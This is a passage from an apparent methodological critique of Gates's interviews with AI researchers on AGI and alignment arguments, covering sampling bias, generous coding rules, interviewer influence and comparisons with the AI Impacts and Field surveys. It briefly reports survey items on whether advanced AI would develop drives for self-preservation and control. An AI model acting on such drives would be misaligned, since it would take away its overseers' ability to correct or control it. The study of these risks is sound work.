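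Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have limited this problem. The interviews also allow a rough check. About 56 of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment, and 30 of them (54%) accepted the alignment argument, compared with 58% overall. People who already knew about alignment therefore can't account for most of the agreement.

The five chosen experts had thought an unusual amount about alignment, but they are too few to change the overall figure by more than a few points. If all five accepted the argument, so did 50 of the other 90 (56%). If none of the five did, the share among the others was 61%.

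The experts could matter more to comparisons within the sample. Gates found more sympathy for the risk arguments among "top researchers", and based this partly on the higher average h-index of people who accepted both arguments. The experts were generally senior, and Gates chose them for their opinions about safety, so a few of them could raise that average noticeably.

Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). But the team compared at least 366 pairs of characteristics and answers, and chance alone would produce about 18 correlations that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The team found 17 and warned against calling them significant.

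### Skeptics got fewer questions

Gates's reluctance to ask skeptics about working on alignment had a large effect on the data:

| What the researcher had said | People | No usable answer on alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen (at some point in the interview) | 73 | 38% |
| Only that AGI won't happen | 21 | 76% |
| Alignment argument valid (at some point) | 55 | 33% |
| Alignment argument never valid | 40 | 68% |
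| Instrumental incentives argument valid (at some point) | 55 | 25% |
| Instrumental incentives argument never valid | 36 | 78% |

Thirteen people said they might be interested in alignment research, which is 24% of the 55 who gave some response to the question and 13% of all 97 interviewees. The true share among the 97 is probably between 13% and 24%. The 13% figure counts everyone who didn't answer as uninterested, which is too harsh because Gates asked the question less often in early interviews, regardless of what people thought. Applying the 24% figure to everyone assumes that the people Gates avoided asking were as interested as those Gates did ask, which is hard to believe.

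The missing answers also make it hard to tell whether people who accepted the alignment argument were more likely to want to work on the problem. Across all interviewees they seem to have been, since 12 of the 55 who accepted the argument were interested in such work or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 40 who never accepted it. But among people with a usable answer, the shares are almost the same, at 12 of 37 and 4 of 13. The 13 skeptics whom Gates did ask may well have been more open-minded than the rest, so neither comparison is conclusive.

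The figure for changed minds has the same weakness. Twenty-four people said they had changed their mind about something (41% of the 58 with an answer and 25% of all 97). Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, and describes the 41% as "inflated".

Some opinions came up without a standard question about them. For example, 17 interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI. The other 80 didn't necessarily disagree, since many may never have discussed it. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) likewise warns that a count from his interviews with 17 AI safety experts shows only that at least that many people held a view and thought it worth mentioning.

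The order of the interviews is also a problem. The 11 open-transcript interviews came last, when Gates was asking about alignment work more often. They included all five chosen experts, and Gates had offered these 11 participants more money. If late interviewees seem more interested in alignment, nobody can tell whether the reason is Gates's growing practice, the kind of person interviewed or the way Gates asked. Separating these explanations would have required mixing these 11 interviews with the others throughout the study and asking everyone the same questions.

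### One "valid" was enough

In an hour's conversation, people contradict themselves, qualify what they said and change their minds. The team used a generous rule to turn this into a yes or no, counting anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid.

This matters because many people did both. At least 18 of the 55 researchers who called the alignment argument valid also called it invalid, and at least 15 of the 55 did so for the instrumental incentives argument. Under the opposite rule, a single "invalid" would count as rejection, and both majorities would disappear:

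| Finding | Any "yes" counts as yes | Any "no" counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment argument valid | 55 of 95 (58%) | At most 37 of 95 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives argument valid | 55 of 91 (60%) | At most 40 of 91 (44%) |
| AGI will happen | 73 of 97 (75%) | 64 of 97 (66%) |

The figures for the two arguments are maximums because some people who never said "valid" may have given an unclear answer rather than a rejection. The opposite rule is no fairer, since it would count as a skeptic somebody who raised one objection and then withdrew it. Together, the two rules give a range that includes 50% for both arguments. The researchers were divided, but we can't safely say that most of them accepted the arguments.

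A better rule might use each person's final position. Gates checked the order of answers for four of the nine people who had said both that AGI would happen and that it wouldn't. All four had said "won't happen" first. Perhaps they had misunderstood the question and corrected themselves, or perhaps Gates persuaded them. If people usually moved from rejecting to accepting the two risk arguments too, the generous rule would come close to counting final positions, but it would measure opinions after a debate with Gates.

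The tags are also uncertain. Sam Huang did most of the tagging, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every tag. The tagging was not blind, so when labeling an unclear answer, Huang could have known what the team hoped to find or what the person had said elsewhere. Cvgig's ambiguous reply to the memo story, for example, left a lot of room for judgment. The team does not appear to have used the usual safeguard of having two people tag the same transcripts independently and reporting how often they agree.

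It is hard to say which way tagging errors would push the results. But 83 transcripts are public, so other researchers could tag most of the interviews again. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the language model Claude to collect common objections from 42 of the transcripts for his own survey. He did not check the team's counts.

### Gates's influence on the answers

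When explaining the two risk arguments, Gates presented only the case in favor, and often replied to objections. A friendly interviewer who belongs to the alignment community, knows the standard replies and is paying for the hour will probably get more agreement than a stranger's questionnaire.

But politeness did not stop many of the researchers from disagreeing with Gates. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 58 told Gates at some point that it was invalid. At least one interviewee, Cvgig, also did not learn until the end that Gates belonged to the alignment community.

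The wording of the two central questions may have done more harm. Each question combined a prediction with the judgment that the outcome would be dangerous, and several common objections reject only the judgment. Researchers told Gates that perfect alignment isn't necessary, that humans have alignment problems too, or that testing would catch failures before release. The team counted all these as reasons for calling the argument invalid. Some who gave both answers may have had a consistent view that the question could not capture.

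Small differences in wording can change answers a great deal. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research organization AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer to the second question was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. AI Impacts could detect this because it gave the two versions to randomly chosen groups. Gates changed the wording from one conversation to another without a plan, so nobody can measure what difference it made.

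The reports of lasting effects have a different weakness. Gates had not measured people's beliefs beforehand and had no comparison group. Field's smaller study had both. He asked AI experts to rate nine statements, gave them one of four short passages to read and had them rate the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The ratings moved slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

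An hour of conversation may well change more minds than a few minutes of reading. It's also easy to say yes when a pleasant interviewer asks whether the conversation had an effect. Optional comments from some participants reassured Gates, because they suggested that the yes answers meant something to many of them.

In the academic study, 95% of participants replied to the follow-up email, so the follow-up figures describe the participants well, including those who had disagreed with Gates. But the figures leave out the people who never replied to the original invitation.

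Another advantage of conversation was that it exposed misunderstandings a questionnaire might have hidden. On a form, the people who took "safety" to mean present-day problems would have ticked "yes". The transcripts also show the reasons behind an answer, so a reader who distrusts the word "valid" can see what the person said.

### How other surveys compare

The closest comparison is AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which ran from June to August and drew on the same 2021 conferences. AI Impacts listed all the authors, randomly divided them between its own survey and another team's, and wrote to everyone in its half whose email address it could find. No description of how Gates chose names is nearly as clear. AI Impacts promised respondents anonymity and used a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes, with no interviewer.

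In 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey to six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers. Field's survey was smaller and less systematic. He wrote mostly to NeurIPS authors, but also to doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts and fellows of an AI safety program.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
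|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's conference authors, 2022 | Probably over 1,800 | 92 | Usually under 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | About 10% |

The survey in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a 15% response rate. A commenter called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey at all. The objection applies more strongly to Gates's study, which had less than a third of that response rate.

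In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation, like Gates's, was vague about the topic, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts also looked up details of nonrespondents and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. Gates had no information on the people who didn't reply, although the similar check on researchers new to alignment is encouraging.

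AI Impacts also put an argument much like Gates's to the researchers in its 2022 survey. It quoted Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem and instrumental incentives, then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Of those who answered, 4% said the problem wasn't real, 14% said it wasn't important, 24% called it moderately important, 37% very important and 21% among the most important problems in the field.

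So 82% thought the problem at least moderately important, with no interviewer present. This makes it unlikely that a wish to please Gates created most of the agreement in the interviews, although Russell's name may have helped. A yes-or-no count would also hide differences in degree, since only 58% thought the problem at least very important. And 40% of respondents thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, so many people evidently took the argument seriously without wanting to put it ahead of other work.

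The difference in AGI forecasts is more surprising, because the AI Impacts survey used a more demanding definition and so should have produced later dates. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years. Of the 73 interviewees who told Gates that AGI would happen, only 23 ever gave a date within 50 years.

The question format may explain some of this, since AI Impacts asked for probabilities and years, while Gates asked an open question after inviting people to imagine the world in 50 or more years. Whatever the cause, Gates's sample and speeches do not seem to have skewed the answers toward expecting AGI unusually soon.

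Field asked separately about some of the claims that Gates had combined. Before the reading, 51% of his respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 43% thought people generally overstated the catastrophic risks. The 51% falls between 44% and 60%, the two possible figures for Gates's instrumental incentives argument. This mildly supports treating the interviewees as divided, though Field's respondents could also choose a neutral answer and his survey came after ChatGPT's release.

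### Answers from before ChatGPT

The interviews are now out of date as forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median predicted date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

Recent surveys also ask different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Gates had no standard question about this, so the 2022 interviews provide no comparable figure.
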